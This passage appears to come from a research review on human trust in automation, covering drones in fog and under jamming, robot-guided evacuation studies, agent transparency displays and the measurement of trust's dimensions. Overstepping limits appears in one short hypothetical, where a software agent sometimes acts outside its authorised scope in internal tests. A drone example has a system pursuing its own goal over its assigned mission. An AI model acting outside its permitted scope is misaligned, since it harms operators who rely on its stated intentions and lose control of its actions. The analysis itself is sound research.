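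Even the forecast of 81.2% is less certain than it looks. If the makers flew 1,000 test flights, only 50 were in degraded conditions, and 35 successes out of 50 are consistent with a true rate from about 56% to 81%. That puts the buyer's overall rate between about 73% and 88%. The forecast also assumes that fog at the buyer's site is like fog at the test site. If it is thicker, the 70% no longer applies, and reweighting the old figures won't correct the forecast.

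Even if she knew the right average, she would not know what to expect on a given morning, when the figure is either 98% or 70%. Her trust has to change with the air to have what Lee and See call temporal specificity.

### Noticing that conditions have changed

To adjust her trust, the operator has to notice the fog, know that it affects this drone, and have some idea how much. If she works from a control room 30 km away, she may not see the fog. Low sun may be even harder to account for, because she can see the bridge well in light that blinds the camera and has no reason to suspect a problem.

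Training and information about reliability can help operators judge when to trust a system. Lee and See cite Masalonis (2000), who described how training made trust more appropriate among air traffic controllers whose decision aids were more reliable in some situations than in others. They also cite Wickens and colleagues (2000), who found that pilots who knew a display's predictions of aircraft paths were only partly reliable divided their attention sensibly between the predictions and the raw data. Lee and See recommend showing operators how a system's past performance has varied with the situation. Okamura and Yamada's result suggests that operators may need a prompt as well as this information.

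Without such help, the operator has to learn from experience, which works poorly when the bad conditions are rare. On the test mix, only 15 of every 1,000 flights take place in degraded conditions and fail. After 50 flights, an operator has a 47% chance of having seen no such failure. Failures in clear air are more common, at 19 in 1,000, because there are so many more clear flights. If she remembers only the failures, she will conclude that weather has little to do with them. She would also have to count the successes in each condition to find that degraded flights fail 15 times as often as clear ones.

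Hidden changes are worse because the operator then has only the outcomes to judge by. A drone whose success rate has dropped from 98% to 70% still has about a one-in-six chance of succeeding on all of its next five flights. Lee and Moray's time-series work showed that trust also takes time to fall after the evidence appears, so a short spell of bad conditions may end before her trust has adjusted. Early experience can slow the adjustment further. Lee and See cite a 1998 study by Fox and Boehm-Davis in which trust was more resilient when reliability started high and declined than when it started low and rose. An operator who trained in clear weather may therefore keep trusting the drone for longer than she should.

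A weakness does less damage when the operator knows about it. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results lowered operators' trust more than a large but constant one, and that people will rely on faulty automation if they know of the fault beforehand. An operator who knows that the drone succeeds on 70% of foggy flights can plan a second pass. If the passes failed independently, two would give her a 91% chance of at least one success, but fog that spoils the first will probably spoil the second.

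### Disposition, situation and experience

Conditions also affect the operator. *Trust in Automation: Integrating Empirical Evidence on Factors That Influence Trust* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015) reviewed 127 experiments from 101 papers published between January 2002 and June 2013, and sorted the sources of variation in trust into three layers. Dispositional trust, as Zhang and colleagues summarise it in a study of automated vehicles, is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which depends on culture, age, gender and personality. Situational trust varies with circumstances such as how busy the operator is, how risky the task seems and how confident she feels. Learned trust comes from what she knew about the system beforehand and what she learns by using it.

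Two operators might both rate their trust in a drone at 60 out of 100 for different reasons. One is wary of all machines but has watched this one succeed many times. The other trusts machines in general, has never flown this model, and is too busy to worry about it. The same failure will probably change their ratings differently, which can't be seen from the score alone. In Lee's model of the pasteurisation plant, the fixed bias for each operator looks like the dispositional layer, since it corresponded to general attitudes towards automation.

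Fog therefore affects trust in two ways. It makes the drone less reliable, which is a good reason to trust it less. It may also make the operator busier and less sure of her own flying, but neither is evidence about the drone. Hoff and Bashir treat the effects of workload and self-confidence as changes in trust, whereas Lee and See treat workload and self-confidence as separate factors that affect reliance directly. Behaviour alone can't show which view is right, because operators who use the automation more when they are busy may trust it more or may have no time to do the job by hand.

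### Why equal trust leads to unequal reliance

An operator deciding whether to use a system usually compares it with doing the job herself, so her self-confidence matters as well as her trust in the system. Both mattered in the simulated pasteurisation plant, where Lee and Moray reported in 1994 that an operator's trust in a particular controller was independent of her self-confidence, so either could change without the other.

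When the environment gets worse, the operator's performance can fall more than the machine's. Suppose fog lowers a drone's success rate from 98% to 70%, and the operator's own rate when flying by hand from 90% to 40%. She should trust the drone less in fog but rely on it more, because its advantage over her has grown from 8 percentage points to 30.

In a 1997 study by Kantowitz, Hanowski and Kantowitz, drivers' trust in a navigation aid and reliance on it dropped further after mistakes in a city they knew than in an unfamiliar one. Both groups saw the aid make errors, but drivers who did not know the streets were less able to navigate without it.

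Risk also changes how people act on their trust. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner et al., 2018) describes experiments in which people recruited online had to find the exit of a simulated maze and could choose to have a robot guide them. Some would lose part of a one-dollar bonus if they were slow. After the robot guided them badly, they tended to report less trust but often chose it again for a second maze, and use fell by only 30%. Their comments suggested that they thought a bad guide was better than none. Others were told that the maze was an emergency and that they would survive only if they found the exit in time. They were 15.1% less likely to use the robot to begin with, and one failure reduced its use by 50%, about as much as it reduced their reported trust. The two versions also differed in pay, and nobody was in real danger in either, so the experiments cannot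 show how people would weigh a risk to their own lives.

Workload mainly affects how well operators check the automation. In experiments by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people who had other tasks besides monitoring highly reliable automation often missed its failures. In an earlier study by Thackray and Touchstone, participants only had to monitor, and they caught almost all the failures. Later experiments found the same problem among experienced pilots and when faults were rare, so inexperience and an unrealistic failure rate do not explain it.

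Lee and See describe this as overtrust, but they also cite a less critical explanation from Moray (2003). Every look at a reliable system takes time from something else, so an operator who checks it only occasionally may be dividing her attention as well as anyone could. She will miss some failures even if her trust is perfectly calibrated. Practice at the task seems to help whichever explanation is right. In a flight simulation, participants became substantially better at spotting later automation failures after returning to manual engine monitoring for ten minutes.

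Time pressure can keep an operator from using a system she trusts, but it can also force her to rely on one she doubts, because she has no time to take over. Moray and colleagues proposed in 2000 that automation should have the final authority over some decisions that people are too slow to make. In those cases, the operator's trust matters before the event, when she or her commander decides whether to switch the system on.

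### Following a robot that had made mistakes

The maze experiments in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) suggested that people stop following a robot that has guided them poorly. The robot went straight to the exit, took a roundabout route, or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. Poor guidance cut reported trust by 53%, and reported trust correlated strongly, at 0.745, with whether people chose to use the robot. Trust and following also dropped greatly in a more realistic online version with a simulated office and an unexpected emergency.

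The researchers then tried it in a real building. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the design. The team recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, without telling them the study's true purpose. A robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, and for some volunteers he made it enter the wrong room and circle twice first. For several others, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. While each volunteer filled in a survey and read an article behind a closed door, the team filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was brightly lit and pointing to an exit at the back of the building, rather than to the way they had come in, which was marked with exit signs.

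In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had watched it perform badly minutes earlier. The other volunteers took part in small exploratory studies of different kinds of failure. Even when the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people did not leave by the safe way they had come in. Robinette told R&D World that only three of the 42 volunteers used the marked exit. Wagner and colleagues later reported that 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail followed it or stood by it, as did all 13 who had not. Their count leaves two people who did neither, rather than three, but the difference doesn't affect the result.

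The experiment shows that most people in that situation followed the robot, but the sample is too small to rule out that the robot's earlier mistakes made some difference. If one person in five would refuse to follow a robot after seeing it fail, a group of 13 would still all follow it about 5% of the time.

It is also unclear how much of this was trust. Afterwards, 81% agreed that following the robot meant they trusted it, but they may have been explaining their own behaviour to themselves. Many had not noticed the exit sign and had looked almost entirely at the robot. Wagner and colleagues accept that, by their definition, people who did not realise they had a choice may not have been trusting the robot. Some said they had not felt in danger or had thought the smoke was part of the experiment. Most had recognised the robot's mistake when it got lost on the way to a meeting room, but they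 may not have thought this made it less reliable about fire exits. The smoke may also have influenced them, because it filled the hallway they had come in by and gave them a reason to try another way out, whatever they thought of the robot.

*Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot Guided Evacuation* (2023) describes a later experiment in which a smoke alarm went off around 112 unsuspecting people and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95% followed it. This supports the earlier finding, from a small sample, that people will follow such a robot, but it is weaker evidence that they will overlook its mistakes.

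The difference between the online and physical results is a reason to be cautious about evidence from simulations, and Wagner argues that researchers in this field should test simulated results with real robots. But the two settings differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. Wagner and colleagues had not measured people's attitudes to risk beforehand, and *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) lists attitudes towards automation, the reason for the emergency and the robot's human likeness among the influences still unexplored. An evacuee's position also differs from an operator's. Robinette, Howard and Wagner point out that an evacuee cannot take control of the robot and can only choose between its directions and her own judgement. Someone who supervises a robot every day knows more about it and has more ways to respond.

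### Drones under jamming

Jamming can leave drone operators in Ukraine unable to respond when they most need to. A small attack drone typically sends video to its operator and receives commands by radio, and it uses satellite signals to find its position. Jammers drown out these signals with noise. If they block both the radio link and the satellite signals, the drone has less information about where it is, and the operator cannot see what it is doing or correct it.

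Onboard software can guide a drone despite jamming, because a camera does not need a radio link. Thorne's *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust too much* reports that Ukraine's defence ministry said in August 2026 that its forces were using more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems to strike targets. The software recognises equipment or people and locks on, so the drone can finish its attack if jamming cuts the link. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when jamming prevents direct control. A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a security news site, argues that full autonomy is still rare and that most systems use autonomy to navigate through jamming, make the final approach or avoid collisions.

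These accounts describe different kinds of reliance. If the operator picks a vehicle, she relies on the software to track it for the last few hundred metres. If the software picks the vehicle after the link is lost, she relies on it to tell a military truck from a civilian one. Neither Thorne nor Semafor gives a success rate for either task under jamming. In both cases, she may have to decide before launch whether to rely on the software, without knowing what conditions the drone will meet near the target.

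Jamming can affect the drone and its supervision at the same time, so averaging each separately understates the danger. In another invented example, the software picks the wrong target on 5% of flights when the link is clear, and the operator catches four in five of those errors, leaving one uncorrected error per 100 flights. Under jamming, the software picks the wrong target on 20% of flights and she catches none of the errors, leaving 20 per 100 flights. If half of all flights meet jamming, the overall rate is 10.5 per 100. A planner who multiplied the average error rate (12.5%) by the average share of errors she misses (60%) would expect only 7.5.

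Jamming can also distort what a drone operator learns from her flights. Of 100 flights, perhaps 60 keep their link and 54 of those succeed, while 40 lose it and 20 of those succeed. If she sees only the outcomes of flights that keep their link, she will record a 90% success rate when the real rate is 74%. She would need another drone, or someone on the ground, to report how the rest ended.

Even with a working link, she may not be able to intervene. The Cipher Brief article says that Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or one every 50 seconds. People still validate the targets, but the article warns that exhausted analysts may approve recommendations they cannot properly assess. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor destroys incoming drones without waiting for a person to approve each interception.

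Jamming also differs from fog because an enemy decides where and when it happens. If drones succeed along one stretch of the front, the enemy has a reason to move jammers there, so last month's mix of clear and jammed flights is a poor guide to next month's. The cause of a failure therefore matters to the operator. An operator who mistakes jamming for a faulty radio may replace the radio and lose another drone on the same route. Lee and See cite a 2001 study by Bisantz and Seong in which failures due to sabotage affected trust differently from hardware or software failures, and they suggest helping operators tell enemy interference from ordinary variation.

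## Purpose and intention: what the system is for and what it will do next

When jamming cuts a drone's link, its operator can no longer see how well it is performing, and her expectations of what it will do next depend on what she thinks its goal is. Lee and See class these judgements under "purpose". The term covers several things, and an operator can be right about one and wrong about another.

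### Four meanings of purpose

*Using a Functional Architecture to Identify Human-Automation Trust Needs and Design Requirements* (Johnson, 2016) describes a hypothetical surveillance drone that a warship could send beyond radio range to identify other vessels. A helicopter crew can do this job now. The crew decide what deserves a closer look, and they can say how sure they are when they report back. The drone would have to make such decisions while out of contact.

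Suppose the operator of such a drone sends it to search for a missing fishing boat. The drone's makers built it to find vessels that might threaten a warship. While out of contact, it detects an unlit speedboat and turns to follow, because its software ranks the speedboat above the search. The operator has come to think of the drone as a lookout that cares about the ship and assumes it would hurry back to warn her of danger, although nobody programmed it to do that.

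| Meaning of purpose | In the example | How the operator could know it |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's intent | Identify vessels that might be a threat | Manual, training, the makers |
| Assigned mission | Find the missing fishing boat | She gave the order herself |
| Current goal | Follow the speedboat | A display, if the link works; otherwise only the drone's behaviour |
| Attributed goodwill | Look after the ship | She can't, because it is her own assumption |

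Every part of the drone works properly here. If it identifies the speedboat, its makers could count the flight as a success, while the operator would count it as a failure. She could not have predicted this from a long record of accurate identifications, because such a record shows how well the drone pursues a goal but not which goal it will pursue when two conflict.

Researchers use "purpose" in more than one of these senses. Lee and See tie it to the designers' intent but also match it with benevolence. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) adopts Lee and See's three bases of trust, but its example of purpose is what an unmanned vehicle is currently doing, such as looking for threats along a route. Two studies of "purpose" may therefore have asked operators about different things.

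Goodwill is different because an operator can attribute it to a machine that has none. Whether machines can have intentions is a separate dispute. Here, a system's current goal means whatever its software is choosing actions to achieve.

### How operators work out what a system is for

Operators learn a system's purpose most directly by being told. According to Lee and See, whether operators attribute a purpose to automation often depends on whether anyone has told them what its designers intended. Operators can read this in a manual before the first flight, but they can't learn from it what goal the drone is pursuing an hour after launch.

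Without a statement of a system's purpose, an operator may rely on its maker's reputation. Lee and See cite research on organisations showing that people trust engineers they have never met because they trust the education and regulation behind the profession. An operator may likewise trust a new drone because it comes from a respected manufacturer. This can mislead her, since people trust an organisation and its members for different reasons. In another study Lee and See cite, employees trusted a supervisor for ability, integrity and benevolence, but trusted the organisation for its support and justice. A manufacturer that has always treated the navy fairly may still have built a drone that ranks speedboats above fishing boats.

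Operators also infer goals from behaviour, which is hard because different goals often lead to the same action. For example, an operator who can see the drone's track on radar but not its plans might think there is an 80% chance that it is searching and a 20% chance that it is following the speedboat. Then it turns north. A drone following the speedboat would make that turn nine times in ten, but a searching drone would make it half the time, so the chance that it is following rises only to 31%. If it then copies the speedboat's next turn, which a searching drone would do one time in ten, the chance rises to 80%. Operators can infer a goal from behaviour only when the other possible goals would have led to different behaviour, and the drone may have used much of its fuel before that happens.

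A statement at the right moment can save the operator this guesswork. In *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024), 82 people each accompanied a four-legged robot through a simulated military mission on a screen. They had to reach a supply drop on time and count possible bombs on the way. The robot kept to the planned route over a bridge in a training run, but turned off early in the main run. Half of the participants got no messages from the robot, while the others heard regular progress updates. At the turn, the robot told this second group that the river had dried up and that there was a faster route.

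Participants rated the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had heard the explanation gave ratings that averaged 1.2 points higher just after the turn and were still 0.8 points higher at the end of the mission. The explanation itself, rather than the routine updates, probably caused the difference, because one group had already been hearing the updates in training and the two groups' ratings did not differ then.

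The explanation raised ratings of ability and integrity but had no significant effect on benevolence, which Kox and colleagues measured with items such as whether the robot would act in the participant's best interest. Participants seem to have taken the explanation as a sign that the robot was competent and honest, without concluding that it cared about them. Benevolence ratings differed between participants whose mission succeeded and those whose mission failed, but they had already differed before anyone knew the outcome, so part of the gap was probably chance.

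### Why knowing the goal is not enough

An operator who knows a system's goals still can't predict its actions unless she knows how it weighs them against each other. Suppose the drone's software gives each option a value, multiplies it by the chance of success and picks the highest result. Finding the fishing boat is worth 100 points, but another hour of searching has a 10% chance of success, so searching scores 10. Identifying the speedboat is worth only 15 points, but has an 80% chance of success, so following it scores 12. The drone therefore leaves the search to follow the speedboat, even though finding the fishing boat is worth far more points.

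An operator who knew only that the drone ranked the missing boat first would expect it to keep searching. If she also knew how the drone chose what to do, she could work out that it would keep searching only if the boat were worth more than 120 points, and she could raise the boat's value before launch. Lee and See call this knowledge of process, and it helps an operator predict what a system will do from what it is for.

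According to Lee and See, an operator can infer how a system works from what it does, and what its designers intended from how it works. She can also start with the designers' intent and predict how the system works and what it will do. Trust suffers when these inferences conflict. Lee and See cite a study of managers by Gabarro (1978), in which a mismatch between the intentions a manager conveyed and what the manager did was particularly damaging. If an operator believes that a drone is on a rescue mission but finds it chasing a speedboat instead, she may also stop trusting its identifications, even though they were accurate.

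### What a transparent display shows

Chen and colleagues, at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida, proposed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model of what an autonomous system's display should convey so that its operator does not have to guess. They use "agent" to mean an autonomous system, and "transparency" to mean how well its interface lets the operator understand its intent, performance, plans and reasoning.

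The SAT model draws on two earlier theories. In 1995 Mica Endsley described situation awareness as perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. In the same year, Rao and Georgeff described software agents in terms of their beliefs (the information they hold about the world), desires (the goals they could pursue) and intentions (the goals they have committed to). The SAT model applies Endsley's three steps to the operator's understanding of the agent.

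Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. If the surveillance drone had a working link, its display might show its position and fuel, the words "following contact 7" and its planned track for the next 20 minutes. The operator could see at once that the drone had left the search, but not whether it had made a mistake or whether it would return.

Level 2 adds the reasoning behind those actions and the constraints on them. The display might show that contact 7 is fast and unlit, that following it scores 12 while the search scores 10, and that the drone has fuel for a 40-minute pursuit. The operator can then see that the drone is working as designed and that the problem is in the values. She might also have information the drone lacks, for example that the speedboat belongs to the coastguard.

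Level 3 adds projections, including the likely consequences, the chance of success and how uncertain these estimates are. The display might give an 80% chance of identifying the speedboat, show that the drone would then have fuel for only half of the search area, and warn that it has no recent wind data. An operator deciding whether to intervene needs to know how the diversion would affect the rest of the mission, and only Level 3 provides this information.

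In Endsley's theory, each level of awareness builds on the one before. Chen and colleagues do not require the levels of information in a display to build on each other this way. They suggest that an operator with seconds to decide might need only the proposed action and the likely outcome, without the reasoning. Nobody had tested that suggestion when Bhaskara (2017) reviewed the research for Australia's defence science agency in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables*.

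Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency always to raise trust, since a display that shows an agent is unreliable should lower it. They judge a display by whether operators accept the agent's good suggestions and reject its bad ones.

A display can't help the operator of Johnson's drone while the drone is out of contact. The drone could store the information and send it on returning to radio range, much as helicopter crews climb to restore contact and then report. But to decide whether to launch, the operator has to know in advance what the drone would do if it met a speedboat. An earlier model by Joseph Lyons (2013), which Bhaskara summarises, covers this better. Its "intentional model" includes why the robot exists and how it pursues that purpose. For instance, an operator should know whether, when and why a robot might override a human order.

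### Testing the levels

Mercado and colleagues tested the SAT model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Each participant played an operator directing several unmanned vehicles of different types. For each mission, a software agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as an alternative. They each completed eight missions with each of three displays. The simplest showed only the basic plans. Another added the agent's reasoning, such as how speed, coverage and the vehicles' capabilities had affected its choice. The fullest also showed uncertainty by fading parts of the chart and the vehicle icons and adding sentences such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

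The agent's recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent. To reject it correctly, participants had to notice that a plan that looked good by the agent's criteria was not what the commander wanted. In terms of the drone example, they were comparing the agent's current goal with the assigned mission.

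Bhaskara gives the rates of correct acceptance and rejection for the two fuller displays and their gains over the simplest one. Subtracting the gains gives the rates for the simplest display. The last two columns of the table combine the rates, weighted for five good recommendations to every three bad ones.

| Display | Good recommendations accepted | Bad recommendations rejected | All decisions correct | All recommendations accepted |
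|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% | 68% | 64% |
| With reasoning | 87% | 67% | 80% | 67% |
| With reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% | 63% |

Participants made about one wrong decision in eight missions with the fullest display, and two or three with the simplest, which showed only the basic plan. People using the simplest display did only a little better than if they had accepted every recommendation, which would have been right 62.5% of the time. Showing the system's reasoning helped people both accept good plans and reject bad ones. Showing uncertainty hardly changed how often they accepted good plans but helped them reject bad ones, perhaps because they could see where to look.

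Participants accepted about two in three recommendations whatever the display showed (last column). Transparency helped them rely on the agent at the right times without making them rely on it more often. An experimenter who counted only how often they followed the agent would have missed this effect.

Bhaskara describes a trust questionnaire with separate items about how the agent analysed information and how it made decisions. Ratings of its analysis did not change, but ratings of its decisions were higher with the fullest display than with the simplest. The agent was wrong equally often with both displays, so the increase could be overtrust. But an agent that shows when it is unsure is easier to use safely, so some extra trust may have been justified. The ratings alone are not enough to tell whether it was, though the operators' decisions clearly improved.

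Workload and response times did not increase in this experiment, but other studies in Bhaskara's review had less consistent results. Wright and colleagues (2016) had people guide a convoy with an agent that recommended route changes. People accepted fewer bad recommendations when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog, but not when it also gave the time of the report. The group given only the reason accepted the fewest bad recommendations and also trusted the agent least.

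Selkowitz and colleagues (2016) found that trust rose when a display showed reasoning and predicted outcomes, but not when it also showed uncertainty. *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) likewise reports no further rise in trust when displays added uncertainty, but Selkowitz is a co-author, so the two results may not be independent. The displays and tasks differed too much to establish whether showing uncertainty helps in general. The case for showing reasons is stronger, at least when they are short.

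These experiments test only part of the SAT model, because even the simplest displays gave people basic Level 1 information, such as the plan or the system's status. The results therefore show what reasoning and projections add to that information, but not how much operators gain from knowing a system's goal.

### A security robot's stated intent

Lyons and colleagues (2021), in *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots*, varied what people were told about a robot's intentions towards others. They showed 320 people a video of a robot guarding an entrance. The robot checked each visitor's credentials and let the visitor in if it could verify them. Otherwise, it told the visitor to return to the security checkpoint. It used a non-lethal device on one of the three visitors. Each participant saw one of eight combinations of the robot's reliability (two levels) and its stated social intent (four versions).

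Like Mayer and colleagues, they measured trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to the robot, and they separately measured how trustworthy people thought it was. Reliability affected both, but they report an effect of stated intent only on perceived trustworthiness. A viewer who heard what the robot intended could apparently find it more trustworthy without becoming more willing to be vulnerable to it.

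The experiment was better able to detect effects of reliability than of stated intent, though. If the groups were equal in size, 160 people saw each level of reliability but only 80 heard each version of the intent. With those numbers, a study will usually detect a difference between the two reliability groups if it is at least about 0.3 standard deviations, but a difference between any two intent groups has to be at least about 0.44. Stated intent may therefore have had a modest effect on trust that the experiment didn't detect.

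Participants were also more favourable to using the robot in military settings than in public ones. The robot and its behaviour were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the job and the people it would be guarding against. The assigned mission therefore affected participants' views separately from anything the robot's makers intended or announced.

The participants watched a video, could not direct the robot and had nothing to lose if it misjudged someone. They were closer to members of the public deciding whether such robots are acceptable than to operators. *Trusting Robocop* (Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues, 2019) had used a similar video to compare men's and women's trust among 200 people recruited online. *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent* (Lyons, Jessup and Vo, 2024) varied the robot's decision authority as well as its benevolence. This is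 a sensible addition, because a well-meaning robot that may use force without asking poses a different risk from one that must get permission.

### Is there more than correlation?

Much of the support for purpose as a separate ground of trust comes from studies in which people who rated a system's purpose highly also used it more. They may do both only because the system works well. If performance correlates at 0.6 with purpose ratings and at 0.6 with use, and nothing else connects the two, they will still correlate at 0.36, even though beliefs about purpose have no influence on use. Kox and colleagues' results show that performance can easily affect other judgements. Overall ratings of the robot differed by 1.6 points depending on whether people learned that the mission had succeeded or failed.

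The security-robot experiment avoids this problem because the researchers chose which statement each person heard and varied it separately from reliability. It is good evidence that stated intent changes how trustworthy a robot seems. Kox and colleagues also assigned people to groups at random, so the higher ratings came from the explanation rather than from differences between the people.

Neither experiment measured reliance. Lyons and colleagues' participants only watched, and Kox and colleagues told theirs to stay close to the robot whatever they thought of it. Mercado and colleagues did measure decisions, but they varied reasoning and uncertainty, not purpose. *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance* (2016) looked at behaviour, with discouraging results. In this study of 364 people, users were more willing to help a robot if it stated its limitations, but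 not if it stated its intentions. Helping a robot is different from relying on it, so this does not refute the idea that purpose matters. But the objection has been answered only for what people think of a system, and remains largely unanswered for how they use it. A better test would give operators the same system with the same record, vary only its stated purpose, and count how often they relied on it when a mistake would have consequences for them.

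### When the stated intention is false

A stated intention is weak evidence of what a system will do, because the maker of a drone gains by describing it as safe and obedient whether or not it is. In their 1953 research on persuasion, Hovland, Janis and Kelley included a speaker's motive to lie among the things that affect trust, and Lee and See classify this motive under purpose.

A statement can also be false without anyone lying. In Kox and colleagues' experiment, half of the people who were told that the river had dried up later learned that it had not fully dried up, when quicksand blocked the crossing and the mission failed. Until then, the explanation had supported their trust as well as it did for those who got across, because the river was out of sight when the robot turned and nobody could check. The explanation still had some value after the failure. The robot that explained itself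 and failed did not score significantly lower than the one that said nothing and succeeded (*p* = 0.14), although with about 20 people in each group the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

Expressed intentions are dangerous because they can raise trust before there is any evidence that they are accurate, and some of that trust may remain after operators discover that they were not. Mercado and colleagues' results don't rule out this danger. Their agent often recommended the wrong plan, but the information its display gave to support transparency was always accurate. Operators made better decisions with these accurate displays, and might make worse ones with displays that gave plausible but false reasons.

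A system's makers can't simply trust its intentions either. Suppose a company builds a software agent and instructs it to stay within its authorised scope, meaning the actions it has permission to take. In internal tests the agent completes its tasks well but sometimes acts outside that scope. A capable agent can do more damage this way than a weak one, so an operator who trusted the agent only for its ability would risk the most harm in the areas where it was most capable.

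Like the drone, the agent has departed from the mission that people assigned to it. It may have a conflicting goal or may have misread its limits, and these causes would need different remedies. An operator who had only been assured that the agent would stay within its scope could not tell whether it would. The company discovers the problem by testing the agent's behavior. An operator who only watched the agent for a while could easily miss such lapses if they were rare, just as she could miss rare failures.

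Statements of intention are still useful if operators can check them. Suppose the operator again thinks there is an 80% chance that her drone is searching, and its display reads "searching". If the display shows that message 95% of the time when the drone is searching and 10% of the time when it is not, she can be 97% sure. She should stay at 80% if the display shows the message 95% of the time whether or not the drone is searching. She can find out which kind of display she has by comparing past messages with the drone's recorded track.

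An announcement such as "returning to the search area by 21:40" is especially useful because the operator will know by 21:41 whether it was true. A general assurance that the drone will act in the ship's interest sets no time at which she can check it. But even a drone with a good record of doing what it announced may never have had a reason to do anything else, for example if it has never met a speedboat during a search.

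## How the dimensions combine, and whether they can be measured separately

Suppose the surveillance drone's display reads "returning to the search area by 21:40", and at 21:39 the drone is back. Its operator has learned something about its performance. She may also conclude that its planning software works properly, and then that its makers meant it to prioritise an assigned search. Lee and See expect people to reason this way, from performance to process to purpose, and also in the opposite direction. If operators do, their judgements of all three will tend to rise and fall together, and researchers will find it hard to measure any one alone.

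### One judgement as evidence for another

Chancey and colleagues (2017) found some support for the chain in an experiment where people worked with a sensor-based alarm and rated its performance, process and purpose. False alarms changed how often people acted on the alarm, partly by changing their trust in it, and there was a significant effect that ran through performance, then process, then purpose. However, that order came from the statistical model, and because people gave the ratings together on one form, the data can't show which judgement they reached first.

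An operator's inferences can also conflict with what she observes, which Lee and See call poor correspondence. For example, she might read in the manual that the drone turns back in fog, then watch it fly into a fog bank. Her beliefs can conflict with each other too, which they call poor coherence. The makers might advertise that the drone puts safety first, while its display shows that it ranks saving fuel higher. The operator then has a reason to doubt the makers or her reading of the display, even though nothing has gone wrong on the flight.

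A contradiction between two of an operator's beliefs weakens her confidence in both, because she often can't tell which is false. Suppose she is 90% sure of the makers' description and, independently, 90% sure that she understands the display. There is then a 19% chance that at least one belief is wrong, including a 9% chance that the description is right and her reading is wrong. Once she learns that both can't be right, her confidence in each should fall to 9/19, or about 47%.

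Lee and See also use research on people to explain why trust in automation sometimes survives a failure and sometimes collapses. Trust can be quite stable when it has several bases and volatile when it has only one. Suppose an operator rates a drone's performance, process and purpose at 80 out of 100 each, and her overall trust is the average. If a crash cuts her performance rating to 50, the average falls to 70. If her trust were based on performance alone, it would fall to 50.

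This protection depends on separate evidence for each basis. An operator who has never read the manual may believe that the software is sound and the makers careful only because the drone has flown well. One crash then undermines both beliefs, along with the belief that the drone is reliable. The hourly plots on the *Royal Majesty* similarly looked like a second check but were not independent evidence. Stable trust can also be risky, because trust that survives an unlucky crash may also survive the first signs of a real fault.

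People's ratings of the bases of trust sometimes change separately. In a 2018 flight simulation by Karpinsky and colleagues, participants steered with a joystick while monitoring four engine gauges with the help of an alert that was 70% reliable. When the steering became more demanding, they rated the alert lower on performance and process but not on purpose. The alert was equally reliable throughout, so they were not calibrating their trust to a change in its reliability.

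### Can strong performance make up for weak moral trust?

The psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman divide trust into performance trust, the expectation that a system is reliable and competent, and moral trust, the expectation that it is ethical, honest and well-meaning. Operators could, for example, rate two drones from 0 to 7 on each kind of trust.

| | Performance trust | Moral trust | Mean | Lower score |
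|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Drone B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A researcher who reports only the mean treats the drones as equally trusted, which assumes that two points of moral trust are worth two points of performance. An operator whose drone must stay out of a hospital's airspace may not accept that trade. She might compare each drone's lower score instead and choose B.

The drones also need different remedies. Making A more accurate could raise its performance rating to 7 and its mean to 4.5, but operators would still doubt it, and engineers need to find out why. If A ignores flight restrictions, the engineers must change the drone. If it obeys them but operators don't know that, they need to see its flight logs. B has no obvious weak point. Its operators may have seen it do middling work, or they may know so little about it that they chose the middle of the scale.

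Whether the two drones tie depends on the questionnaire. Malle and Ullman's first version has eight performance items and eight moral items, so averaging all the answers gives 4 for both drones. Their second version has eight performance items and twelve moral items, which gives 3.6 for A and 4 for B. Researchers also treat an item as missing if a participant marks it "Does Not Fit". If an operator marks every moral item that way because she thinks a drone can't be honest or dishonest, A's mean is 6.

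There is little evidence on whether people make such trades. Lee and See cite organisational research by Sitkin and Roth (1993) in which procedures meant to demonstrate reliability could fail to build trust if they ignored people's concerns about values. This would limit how far reliability can compensate for such concerns, at least in trust between people.

*Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023) combined statistical models from studies that used trust questionnaires. It sorted the answers into capability-based trust, structural trust (the belief that the system will follow norms and rules) and affective trust (the belief that it will support the user's goals). The table gives the partial correlation between each type and general trust, meaning the correlation that remains after accounting for the other factors in a study.

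| Type of trust | Partial correlation with general trust | 95% interval | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-based | 0.47 | 0.26 to 0.67 | 7 |
| Structural | 0.40 | 0.34 to 0.46 | 5 |
| Affective | 0.37 | 0.17 to 0.57 | 8 |

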